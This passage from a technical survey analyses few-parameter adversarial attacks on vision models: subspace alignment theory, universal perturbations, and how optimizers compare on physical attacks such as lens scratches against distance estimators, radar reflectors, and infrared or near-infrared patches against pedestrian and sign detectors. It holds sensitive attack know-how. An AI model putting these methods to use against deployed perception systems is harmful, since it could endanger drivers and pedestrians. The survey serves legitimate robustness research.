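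In the same experiments, the success rate dropped markedly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that succeeded on ImageNet more than 98% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates, or about 1% of the total. But ten percent of an ImageNet picture is still about 15,000 numbers, hundreds of times more than any few-parameter attack has, so these results don't show that an attacker can give up almost every dimension without much loss. Godfrey and colleagues also used only random subspaces, and they point out that most published attacks choose theirs more carefully.

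### What a well-chosen subspace changes

Dohmatob and colleagues worked out what a careful choice can achieve. Their theory covers classifiers with two classes, and it begins with each picture's margin,

m(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient. (For a flat boundary, this is exactly the distance to the boundary.) They then look at how well a subspace V lines up with the gradients at different pictures. If the alignment is at least α for all but a share δ of the pictures, they call V "adversarially viable" at that level.

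Alignment at the starting point isn't enough, because the gradient may turn as the picture changes. They therefore assume that the gradient turns at a limited rate, so that an attacker who follows its projection onto V keeps making progress. They also set aside the share γ of pictures whose gradients are too weak to follow. Under these assumptions, a change of size ε within V can flip at least

P(m(X) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

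of the pictures, provided ε is not too large. The first term is the share of pictures whose margin is at most αε/2. If the score f is convex and the alignment never exceeds α, the success rate also can't be higher than P(m(X) ≤ αε). In that case, an attacker in a badly aligned subspace can do no better than an unrestricted one whose changes are smaller by the factor α.

For a random subspace, α is about √(k/d), as before. But the attacker could instead collect the gradient directions at many pictures and find the k directions that capture most of their variation. These are the leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, which is at most 1. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that for any α below √s, the share of pictures with an alignment below α is at most

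(1 − s) / (1 − α²).

Suppose that nine directions gave s = 0.8 (an invented figure). At α = 0.5 the bound is 0.2/0.75, or about 27%, so at least 73% of the pictures would have an alignment of 0.5 or more. With a flat boundary, those pictures would need a change at most twice as large as the smallest possible one, instead of 129 times as large.

Whether real classifiers have such an s has to be tested. Dohmatob and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues from 1,000 examples for each of several small networks, including one that tells the handwritten digit 0 from 8. The largest eigenvalue was far above the others, and the rate at which changes along that one direction fooled the networks rose rapidly with the size of the change. These were easier tests than a network with a thousand classes would be. A linear classifier with two classes has the same gradient everywhere, so a strong shared direction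 is unsurprising in a network that separates two digits.

Unless the boundary bends sharply towards the picture, a few-parameter attack on a large picture has to make large changes, use directions well aligned with the gradient, or do both. A structured rule doesn't guarantee that alignment. Brightening or darkening a whole picture evenly is a highly structured change with only one parameter, yet *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) shows that its expected alignment with the gradient is zero if the gradient's positive and negative entries balance out on average. Particular pictures may still be sensitive to brightness, but the rule has no built-in advantage over random noise.

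### Evidence from low frequencies

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine grain. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error, to the broadest waves. The attacker had full access to an ImageNet classifier. The table compares the size of the resulting changes with the prediction for a random subspace, √(d/k). Sizes are square roots of the average squared error, relative to the attack on all pixels.

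| Dimensions | Success rate | Relative size of change | Prediction for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 56% | 2.4 | 32 |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every picture. The mean squared error was 2.5 times as large (Guo and colleagues call it roughly three times), whereas a random subspace should have made it 64 times as large. So low frequencies are much better aligned with this classifier's gradients than random directions are. The last row is harder to interpret, because its average covers only the easier pictures if it leaves out the failed attacks.

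Guo and colleagues also added random noise of equal size to 1,000 pictures, without any search, and the noise caused more errors when they confined it to low frequencies. They cite a separate finding that attacks confined to high frequencies don't get the same benefit. Those attacks also have fewer dimensions, so a smaller space alone doesn't explain the result.

This is encouraging for attacks with broad patches of light or shadow, since such patches consist mostly of low frequencies. It is less encouraging for the one-pixel attack, because a single bright pixel spreads its energy almost evenly over all frequencies. Also, 147 dimensions is still many more than 20, and the success rate had already dropped to 56% at 147, as one would expect if the restriction removed errors faster than the alignment could compensate.

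### Evidence from universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that fools a classifier when added to almost any picture. Once someone has found the pattern, an attacker has to set at most one number, the pattern's strength. Such patterns can exist only if the classifier's weak directions are similar from picture to picture.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the pattern by going through a set of pictures. Whenever the current pattern did not change the network's label for a picture, they added the smallest extra change that would. Patterns that altered no pixel value by more than 10 levels changed the label on between 78% and 94% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. On one network, a pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed the label on 85% of the pictures, while random patterns of the same norm changed it on 10%.

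One study investigated the cause by computing the direction of the smallest adversarial change for each picture and analyzing all these directions together. A few components accounted for much more of the variation than they would have if the directions had been random. A random pattern drawn from the span of the 100 leading components fooled the classifier on about 38% of a separate set of pictures, nearly four times the rate for ordinary random patterns.

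*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports the closest match to a few-parameter attack. Random patterns drawn from five leading directions had an average fooling rate of 36%. The attacker didn't search the five dimensions, so the attainable success rate must be higher.

A few pictures are enough to find the shared directions. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the pattern that most disturbs one of a network's early or middle layers, averaged over a batch of 64 pictures. The best pattern for each of three networks fooled that network on between 44% and 60% of 50,000 pictures, and patterns from one network often worked on the others. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports one pattern that disrupts several large models for analyzing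 tissue images, while random noise of the same magnitude has a negligible effect.

Gradients may not fully explain this. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) traces universal perturbations to a shared low-dimensional subspace in which the decision boundary is positively curved along most directions. The perturbations lie along strongly curved directions, and a flat model of the boundary leaves out this curvature.

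Even the best direction shared across pictures is a compromise, so it needs a larger change than the best direction for a single picture. A random direction needs a norm of 20,000 to cause an error, which implies that the smallest change for a typical ImageNet picture has a norm of about 52. A universal pattern is ten times better aligned than a random direction, so it needs a norm of 2,000, but that is still nearly 40 times the smallest change.

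An attack that uses a universal perturbation has one parameter or none, but researchers found the perturbation by searching all 150,000 or so dimensions with full access to the network. The designer of a rotation or light attack does no such search. Universal perturbations prove that a few directions can contain errors for most pictures, but they don't show that a rule somebody chose because it is natural or easy to produce will happen to include those directions.

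### Evidence from low-rank structure

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial perturbations have low-dimensional structure in general. The proof treats the network as linear near the image. The smallest adversarial perturbation then points along the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of how each class score responds to each input value. The Jacobian has one row per class, so for an ImageNet classifier the perturbation lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions.

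This is correct but of little use to an attacker with nine fixed parameters. The Jacobian differs from picture to picture, so each picture has its own space of up to 1,000 dimensions, and the proof doesn't show that these spaces overlap.

Their measurements also count a perturbation as "low rank" even when it has many parameters. They treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix of pixels and kept only the top 20% of its singular values, which measure how much each of the matrix's simplest building blocks contributes. The median ℓ2 norm rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. But for a 224 by 224 pixel image, such a matrix still has about 18,000 free parameters per channel, or about 54,000 in all.

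Another experiment is more relevant because it tests whether useful directions transfer between models. Liu and colleagues collected gradients from one network on 9,000 ImageNet pictures and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on these gradients. They then restricted black-box attacks on other networks to perturbations the autoencoder could produce. Against a bird species classifier, the median ℓ2 norm of the perturbation fell from 2.64 to 0.82.

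Restricting an attack can't make the smallest adversarial change any smaller, because the full space contains every perturbation that the restricted attack can make. The restriction helped here by improving the search, since the original attack hadn't come close to the smallest change. It could do so only because the smaller space still contained small adversarial changes.

The result is also evidence against simple versions of the alignment argument. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a flat subspace spanned by 9,024 leading gradient components, the attack did about as well as the original one. The autoencoder's output isn't limited to a flat subspace, and they attribute the difference to curved structure that a flat subspace misses.

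### Rotations and lights don't move in straight lines

All the theorems above concern changes that an attacker adds to a picture from a flat subspace, where the sum of two allowed changes and any multiple of an allowed change are also allowed. Rotated pictures don't form a flat subspace, because adding two rotated copies of a photograph gives a double exposure, not another rotated photograph. As the angle increases, the picture traces a curve through image space. With k parameters, the transformed pictures form a curved surface of up to k dimensions.

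For small settings the theorems still apply approximately. If θ = 0 leaves the picture unchanged, then

g(x, θ) ≈ x + Jθ,

where column i of the matrix J holds the rate at which each pixel value changes as the attacker turns up setting i. These k columns span a flat subspace that touches the surface at the original picture, and its alignment with the classifier's gradient determines how quickly a small change does damage. For rotation the columns depend on the picture, so the subspace is neither random nor the same for every picture.

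The approximation soon fails as the rotation grows. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves less than 2 pixels when the picture turns by one degree, but 52 pixels when it turns by 30. After a 30-degree turn, the pixel at a given place shows a different part of the scene, and the original rates of change are almost useless for predicting its value. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, so √(d/k) cannot predict the success rates of their attacks.

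Curvature can help the attacker, because a curved surface with few parameters may pass through many directions. For example, a square patch of light 20 pixels wide might have two parameters for its position and one for its brightness. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has room for 121 such patches side by side. No two share a pixel, so the changes they make to the picture are all perpendicular to one another. This three-parameter attack therefore has at least 121 independent directions to choose from, though it can use only one at a time.

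Choosing among the patches helps, but only to a limited extent. If the gradient is unrelated to the patches, the best of 121 directions has nearly three times the alignment of a typical one. The required change is then about 140 times the smallest possible, compared with 224 times for a flat random subspace with three dimensions. If the attacker could light all 121 patches at once, each with its own brightness, the factor would fall to about 35, but the attack would have 121 parameters. The one-pixel attack gains in the same way, since its two position settings determine which three colour values change. In practice the gradient is probably related to the patches, because a classifier is likely to respond more to light on the object than to light on the background, and an attacker who can move the patch can put it on the object.

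## How do different optimizers compare on the same few-parameter attack?

Whether an attack finds the errors in a small parameter space may depend on the optimizer. Few researchers have compared several optimizers on the same attack, and some of those who did were defending an optimizer they had already chosen.

In several of these attacks, one setting has to work on many pictures, so the optimizer scores it on all of them. Below, an evaluation means one such score, which takes one query per picture.

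### Four parameters

The lens-scratch attack of He and colleagues has the fewest parameters: an angle and an offset for each of two scratches. A bright light, such as a headlight, turns a scratch into a streak across the image, which distorts the model's distance estimate. The scratches are permanent, so the same pair has to work on 3 to 20 frames of the same vehicle.

The model returns a distance instead of a label, so there is no attack success rate. He and colleagues measure how far the attack shifts the relative error, (predicted distance − true distance) / true distance. A shift of −29% makes a car 20 metres away seem about 6 metres closer than the model would otherwise put it. They optimized separately for making vehicles seem closer and farther away. The table gives the average shifts for one model, MonoDepth2:

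| Optimizer | Evaluations | Day, closer | Day, farther | Night, closer | Night, farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 20 | −19.3% | +9.5% | −23.9% | +5.7% |
| CMA-ES | 100 | −20.3% | +14.3% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| CMA-ES | 200 | −22.0% | +16.4% | −33.4% | +11.3% |
| Differential evolution | 360 | −22.2% | +17.3% | −33.3% | +10.8% |
| Particle swarm | 440 | −21.0% | +17.1% | −33.0% | +11.1% |
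| L-BFGS | 450 | −16.8% | +6.6% | −28.6% | +5.2% |

He et al. call the effects of CMA-ES, differential evolution and particle swarm comparable, and they prefer CMA-ES because it needed only 100 evaluations. The other two did slightly better in every column, by up to 4.2 percentage points, but they used about four times as many evaluations. With 200 evaluations, CMA-ES comes within about one percentage point of both. L-BFGS is clearly weaker at making vehicles seem farther away, even with the largest budget.

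The first row is the most informative for the claim that the search is easy. CMA-ES used a population of 20, so 20 evaluations ended the run before it could use any results to adjust its search. It only drew 20 settings from a normal distribution and kept the best. This achieved about 80% of the average effect of the full 100-evaluation search and beat L-BFGS in three of the four columns.

The good settings seem to lie in wide regions, which would explain why random sampling does so well. He et al. simulated careless engraving by rotating the optimized scratches by a fixed angle. The daytime "closer" attack kept 84% of its effect after a 10-degree error and 65% after a 20-degree error. It was more sensitive to the offset, keeping 41% after an error of 10% of the full range.

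Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. At night, the "closer" effect was −30.3% with 60 evaluations and −29.1% with 100, although extra evaluations can't make the best setting in a run worse. Changing only the population size of CMA-ES, with the budget still at 100, moved the same figure by up to 3.6 points, nearly as much as the gap between CMA-ES and differential evolution.

The optimizers' scores also come from the same frames they searched on, so a lead of one or two points may not hold on new frames. In a separate test on unseen scenes and vehicles, scratches optimized against MonoDepth2 kept between 32% and 87% of their effect, depending on the condition.

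He and colleagues tested random scratches as a control. For MonoDepth2, the average shift was −3.0% by day and −7.8% at night. For the other two distance models, random scratches shifted the error by −3.3% to +6.2%, while the strongest optimized attacks reached −32.4% and +35.9%. A typical random scratch therefore has much less effect than an optimized one, though closer and farther shifts partly cancel in an average.

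This control doesn't test random search, because a random search keeps its best draw. The best of 20 independent draws has a 95% chance of being in the top 14% of settings, and the best of 100 has the same chance of being in the top 3%. He and colleagues did not report the best of 100 random scratches, so we can't tell how much CMA-ES gained by learning.

### Thirteen parameters

With 13 parameters, the optimizers differ much more. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues) simulates an attack on classifiers that recognize military vehicles in radar images. The attacker places four corner reflectors, which return a bright echo, on or near the vehicle. Each reflector has two position coordinates and a tilt. Their compass directions stay 90 degrees apart, so one shared angle sets all four and brings the total to 13 parameters.

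The attacker doesn't know where the radar will be, so a single arrangement has to work from every direction. Each evaluation covers roughly 70 to 140 pictures of the vehicle, depending on its type. Lemeire and colleagues gave every optimizer the same budget, about 2,400 evaluations, and averaged the success rates over ten vehicle types:

- Bayesian optimization: 35.0%
- particle swarm: 48.1%
- differential evolution: 48.6%
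- genetic algorithm: 63.6%

The best of nine combinations of mutation and recombination rates raised the genetic algorithm's success rate to 69.1%. When the reflectors' positions and angles were random except for their 90-degree spacing, the success rate was 7.4%, so the reflectors' brightness alone does not explain the attack's success.

The 7.4% also estimates the average failing fraction, since it is the chance that one random setting causes an error on one picture. If every picture had exactly that failing fraction, and the attacker could choose a new arrangement for each, 39 random draws would give a 95% chance of success. The real search is harder because one arrangement must work on all the pictures. When the attacker knew the radar's direction, a single reflector with two free coordinates achieved a 99.2% success rate, with a population of 40 and 15 iterations.

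Lemeire and colleagues suspect that Bayesian optimization did badly because its Gaussian process fitted the loss poorly. The Bayesian method TuRBO was among the best in Nugent and Deng's search, which also had 13 parameters, so Bayesian methods need not do badly with that many parameters.

Their parameters describe a room containing a chair and other objects, and the network has to mark which pixels belong to the chair. Each of six optimizers made a million queries per network, looking for the scene with the largest loss. The loss is the average over pixels of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A loss of 4.7 corresponds to a p of about 1% at a typical pixel, and a loss of 0.07 to about 93%. The figures are averages over five networks for each kind of training:

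| Optimizer | Worst loss, standard training | Worst loss, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| CMA-ES | 4.52 | 0.07 |
| TuRBO | 4.44 | 1.71 |
| Differential evolution | 2.59 | 0.16 |
| Independent random draws | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| DIRECT-L | 0.01 | 0.58 |

(DIRECT-L divides the space into ever smaller boxes and tests their centres.)

Against the standard networks, three of the guided methods get nearly the same result. Differential evolution gets a similar result, 4.35, when the networks are trained with a different standard algorithm. Independent random sampling does far worse, even with a million queries. So even with only thirteen parameters, random sampling does not always find the worst errors, though it did find milder ones.

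The ranking did not hold against the adversarially trained networks. TuRBO found by far the most difficult scenes, while CMA-ES and differential evolution did worse than random draws. Nugent and Deng had trained these networks on difficult scenes that CMA-ES proposed, which may have made them especially resistant to it.

Even six optimizers together missed some errors. When Nugent and Deng tested every network on the worst scenes found for all the others, the average worst loss of the adversarially trained networks rose from 1.77 to 2.16. An earlier version of the scene generator had only 11 parameters, but a slight change in an object's position or size could abruptly change its colour. With that version, the loss rose from 1.13 to 3.11 in the same test. The later, smoother version was easier to search despite having two more parameters.

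### More than twenty parameters

The comparison on infrared pedestrian detectors in *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* has wide gaps too, but its attack, AdvGrid, does not really have few parameters. It lays a grid of 8 by 8 cells over the pedestrian, and each cell is either cold or empty. That makes 64 yes-or-no settings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns. The work dates from 2024, before the scratch and reflector studies. These are its success rates and average numbers of queries:

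| Optimizer | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random optimization | 58.6% | 253 |
| Particle swarm | 62.5% | 188 |
| Differential evolution | 74.7% | 143 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 118 |

The genetic algorithm used a population of 50 for 10 generations, so it made at most 500 queries per picture. The average query counts seem to include every failure as 500 queries. For example, the average was 470 against a detector where the attack succeeded only 6% of the time.

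If so, the genetic algorithm's successes took about 22 queries each on average. Its first generation consisted of 50 random patterns, so more than half of its successes must have come from those patterns, before any selection or crossover. This fits with random optimization succeeding on 58.6% of the pictures. The genetic algorithm's advantage then lies in the harder pictures that random patterns rarely solve. (The same calculation gives particle swarm an implausible two queries per success, so its failures may have had a smaller cap.)

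*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack on traffic-sign recognition that arranges 16 to 192 small patches, each with two coordinates, for a total of 32 to 384 parameters. On this attack, a stepwise random search beat particle swarm, a genetic algorithm and an evolution strategy.

Against a sign classifier, the stepwise search succeeded 90.6% of the time on average, about twice as often as random placement. Against a detector, it succeeded 98.3% of the time with an average of 56 queries, while particle swarm, the runner-up, succeeded 91.8% of the time with an average of 99 queries. The stepwise search used a schedule designed for this attack, moving half of the patches at first and only one at a time by the end.

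### Why removing and adding parameters can both lower success

Lemeire and colleagues also varied which numbers the genetic algorithm could set, using four reflectors each time:

| Numbers the optimizer sets | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 8 | 59.8% |
| Positions and one shared direction | 9 | 64.8% |
| Positions and tilts | 12 | 60.0% |
| Positions, tilts and one shared direction | 13 | 69.1% |
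| Positions, tilts and four separate directions | 16 | 47.3% |

Fixing all the angles removes arrangements that would have worked, so it can lower the highest success rate the attack can reach. A reflector's tilt and direction control how strongly it shines from each viewpoint, and Lemeire and colleagues consider this fine control vital to the attack.

Freeing the four directions enlarges the search space. Every arrangement with 90-degree spacing is still available, so the best possible arrangement can't be worse than before. The 22-point drop must come mainly from the search, which has more bad arrangements to get past.

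The geometry suggests why there are so many bad ones. A reflector shines strongly over only a quarter of the circle. Four reflectors spaced 90 degrees apart cover the whole circle, but if their directions are random and independent, a given viewpoint has a (3/4)⁴ chance, or about 32%, of having no reflector facing it. From such a viewpoint, the vehicle looks almost unchanged. If the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time from the other 68% of viewpoints and never elsewhere, its overall success rate would be 47.2%, close to the observed 47.3%. The match may be partly luck, since an optimizer should cover more of the circle than random directions do, but lost coverage could plausibly account for the whole drop.

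The 90-degree rule works as prior knowledge because it replaces four numbers with one and mostly excludes arrangements that leave gaps. Fixing the tilts removes four numbers, but it also excludes useful arrangements.

Adding parameters can also raise the success rate. It was 40.7% with three reflectors (10 parameters) and 82.2% with eight (25 parameters). Three reflectors leave a quarter of the circle uncovered, whereas with eight, at least two are visible from everywhere. In one experiment, three extra parameters lowered the success rate by 22 points, while in another, twelve extra parameters raised it by 13 points.

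AdvGrid shows a similar trade-off as its grid gets finer:

| Grid | Yes-or-no settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 40.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 83.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 80.0% |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 71.7% |

The coarsest grid allows only 16 patterns, so 500 queries will almost certainly try them all, and 40.6% should be close to the attainable rate. If all the grids cover the same area, the 12 by 12 grid can reproduce every pattern of the 4 by 4 grid by giving each 3 by 3 block of cells a single colour. In that case its attainable rate is at least as high as the 4 by 4 grid's, and the genetic algorithm lost 12 points because it failed to find patterns that the finer grid can produce.

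Lens scratches show the same pattern, but more weakly. With 100 evaluations in each case, going from one scratch (2 parameters) to four (8 parameters) strengthened the night-time "closer" effect from −23.0% to −40.3%. Going from three scratches to four slightly weakened the "farther" effects, from 16.1% to 15.6% by day and from 9.1% to 8.8% at night. A fourth scratch can be placed where it has almost no effect, so these small drops probably reflect an incomplete search or chance.

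### The comparisons side by side

| Attack | Parameters | Target | Budget per optimizer | Results, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens scratches, He and colleagues | 4 | Distance estimation | 100 to 450 evaluations | Night, closer: L-BFGS −28.6%, CMA-ES −29.1%, particle swarm −33.0%, differential evolution −33.3% |
| Radar reflectors, Lemeire and colleagues | 13 | Vehicle classification | About 2,400 evaluations | Bayesian 35.0%, particle swarm 48.1%, differential evolution 48.6%, genetic 63.6% |
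| Chair scenes, standard training, Nugent and Deng | 13 | Marking the chair's pixels | 1,000,000 queries | Loss: DIRECT-L 0.01, random 0.57, differential evolution 2.59, TuRBO 4.44, CMA-ES 4.52, genetic 4.70 |
| Chair scenes, adversarial training, Nugent and Deng | 13 | Marking the chair's pixels | 1,000,000 queries | Loss: CMA-ES 0.07, differential evolution 0.16, random 0.38, DIRECT-L 0.58, genetic 0.62, TuRBO 1.71 |
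| AdvGrid | 64 (yes or no) | Pedestrian detection | Up to 500 queries for the genetic algorithm | Random 58.6%, particle swarm 62.5%, differential evolution 74.7%, genetic 80.0% |
| Near-infrared patches | 32 to 384 | Traffic-sign detection | 56 and 99 queries used on average by the best two | Particle swarm 91.8%, stepwise random search 98.3% |

The last column can't be compared between rows, because the attacks have different targets and measures. A success rate also hides differences that the worst loss shows. If any loss above 0.5 counted as a success in the standard chair scenes, both random draws and the genetic algorithm would succeed on average, although the genetic algorithm's worst scene had a far higher loss.

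### How far to trust the rankings

Unequal budgets distort the scratch comparison the most. Differential evolution and particle swarm had about four times as many evaluations as CMA-ES, so correcting for this makes CMA-ES look more efficient. Lemeire and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of evaluations, but they further tuned only the winner, the genetic algorithm, which gained 5.5 points from adjusting two settings. Similar tuning might have helped differential evolution and particle swarm, though they would have needed about 15 points to match the genetic algorithm's result before this extra tuning.

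Chance is harder to rule out, because the rankings for the scratches, the reflectors and AdvGrid rest on one average per optimizer, with no measure of how much that average would vary if the search were run again. The half-point gap between particle swarm and differential evolution on the reflectors is therefore no evidence that either is better. Nugent and Deng averaged over five networks per training method, which helps, but they also ran each search only once per network.

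These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of the attack's own optimizer, because the attack's designers usually know that optimizer best and may run the others with default settings. The near-infrared study introduces its comparison as a way "to confirm the superiority of our optimization", and the optimizer designed for the attack wins. AdvGrid's genetic algorithm also comes first in its own comparison.

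This bias can't explain all the results. He and colleagues chose CMA-ES even though two other optimizers had slightly stronger effects. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* (2026) reports that plain random search consistently beat both CMA-ES and a Bayesian method, and suggests that those two got trapped in local optima. Nugent and Deng were comparing ways of training networks, so they had little reason to favour any one optimizer in the attacks.

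These results support the weak version of the claim fairly well, that different kinds of optimizer can succeed. Several kinds mislead the distance models, and even the worst optimizer for the radar reflectors succeeded nearly five times as often as random placement. But saying that "almost any search method" works is too strong. In a million queries, DIRECT-L found almost no failures in the standard chair networks, and CMA-ES did only a little better against the adversarially trained ones.

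The strong version holds roughly for the four-parameter scratches, excluding L-BFGS, and fails for both 13-parameter attacks. The 29-point spread among the reflector optimizers is too wide for tuning alone to explain, and those optimizers had equal budgets. But with only one attack at four parameters and two at 13, we can't tell where between those numbers the choice of optimizer begins to matter, or whether the number of parameters causes the difference. The 13-parameter searches also had harder tasks, since one had to find a single arrangement for every viewpoint and the other had to find the worst possible scene.

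None of the few-parameter attacks in the table targets a classifier of ordinary photographs. Optimizers have been compared on such classifiers for one-pixel attacks, including by Roith and colleagues, and for rotations and shifts, where Engstrom and colleagues compared grid search, random draws and gradient ascent. For the scratches and reflectors, the most useful missing result is a plain random search with the same budget as the other optimizers. Lemeire and colleagues report the success rate of random reflector arrangements, and He and colleagues report the average result of random scratches, but an attacker would try many and use the best one.

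## Why do gradient methods often do worse with few parameters?

Engstrom and colleagues, for example, compared gradient ascent with the best of ten random draws for attacks that use rotations and shifts. Gradient ascent had full access to the network and took 200 steps, yet the best random draw did more damage to every classifier in the comparison.

The attacks targeted classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32) and ImageNet (299 by 299). The attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, or 24 on ImageNet. Gradient ascent started from a random rotation and shift. Each step was 1% of each parameter's range, so 200 steps were enough to cross the range twice.

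The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. "Pixel-trained" classifiers were trained on pixel attacks with an ℓ∞ limit. "Rotation-trained" classifiers were trained on random rotations and shifts, drawn from either the attacker's range or a wider one. "No cropping" means training without the usual random crops.

| Classifier | No attack | One random draw | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 draws | Grid |
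|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, rotation-trained | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, rotation-trained, wider | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no cropping | 90.3 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
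| CIFAR-10, rotation-trained | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation-trained, wider | 88.8 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, no cropping | 70.8 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet, rotation-trained | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, rotation-trained, wider | 66.2 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, gradient ascent lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw. Since it also started from a random setting, its 200 steps added almost nothing. On the standard MNIST classifier, it lowered accuracy by 14 points more than one draw did, but grid search lowered it by 54 points more than gradient ascent.

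Ten random draws also succeeded much less often than the grid, because pictures differ in how easily they fail. One random draw fools the standard ImageNet classifier on about 17% of the pictures it had classified correctly. If every picture failed on 17% of draws, ten draws would succeed on about 84% of pictures, but they succeeded on only 37%. Most pictures fail at only a few grid points, while a sizeable minority fail at a fifth or more of the grid points.

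### The shape of the loss

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few random pictures while varying the angle and the sideways shift. The surfaces had many peaks, most of them low. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. They also marked which angles fooled an ImageNet classifier on each of 50 pictures. These angles often formed several separate intervals, so a small turn might cause an error, a slightly larger one might not, and a still larger one might again.

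The settings also interact. On the standard MNIST classifier, a grid of rotations alone reduced accuracy to 71%, and a grid of shifts alone to 90%. A grid of both together reduced it to 26%, so many pictures fail only under particular combinations of angle and shift.

In the earlier pixel-attack experiments that Engstrom and colleagues cite, by contrast, gradient ascent consistently found pixel changes that produced a high loss, and the peaks had similar heights. A local search that stops at the nearest peak loses little when all the peaks are about equally high. On the rotation surfaces, the nearest peak is often too low to change the label.

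### How a small parameter space can trap a local search

The chain rule shows how traps can arise. Let ∇ₓL be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let J again be the matrix of the pixels' rates of change, with one column per setting. The gradient with respect to the settings is then

∇_θL = Jᵀ∇ₓL.

The gradient with respect to the parameters is zero whenever the pixel gradient is perpendicular to all k columns of J. With three parameters, that takes only three conditions. An attacker who controlled every pixel could still increase the loss from such a point, but the rule doesn't allow any of the changes that would increase it.

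A loss with no peaks at all can acquire them in this way. Suppose a picture has just two pixel values, u and v, and the loss is 0.1u + v. An attacker who controls both can always increase the loss by raising them. Now suppose a rule with one setting fixes u = θ and v = sin θ, so the loss becomes

0.1θ + sin θ.

Between θ = 0 and θ = 15, this function has three peaks, with heights of about 1.16, 1.79 and 2.42. Gradient ascent with small steps ends at the lowest peak if it starts below θ = 4.6. A single random start leads to the highest peak only 27% of the time, but with ten random starts, at least one reaches it 96% of the time.

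A point where the gradient vanishes is also less likely to be a peak when there are many free directions, because the loss must fall in every one of them. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down along each of k independent directions, the chance of a peak would be 1/2ᵏ. This chance is one in eight for three parameters and about 10⁻⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Real curvatures don't satisfy this assumption, so these figures only illustrate the tendency.

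The range of the changes also matters. A pixel attack usually keeps each value close to the original, and over that short distance the first gradient often remains a good guide. It soon becomes unreliable for a rotation, which follows a curve through image space. In the example above, the bends in the curve create the traps, and a straight line through the same two-value space would have none.

### When the gradient is missing or misleading

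Gradient ascent also works only if small changes in the settings change the loss. If a patch of light has raised its pixels to the maximum value of 255, clipping removes any further increase, so the gradient for brightness is zero. A pixel's row number must be a whole number, so it has no gradient. An attacker who sees only the predicted label sees no effect from a change too small to alter that label.

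Rotation largely avoids these problems because Engstrom and colleagues compute each new pixel as a smooth blend of its neighbours. They had gradients, so missing gradients can't be the main reason for the failure. Three-dimensional scenes are harder because standard rendering software includes steps that have no derivative.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested two ways to get gradients when some rendering steps have no derivatives. They rendered 30 virtual objects, such as a school bus, and searched over six numbers, three for an object's position and three for its orientation. They tried to make the classifier return a particular wrong label, chosen from the 50 that earlier random searches had produced most often for that object. The first method estimated gradients by changing each number slightly and rendering the scene again. The second used a special renderer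 that replaces the steps without derivatives with smooth approximations.

| Search method | Median share of attempts that reached the label | Median probability of that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Estimated gradients | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from the special renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

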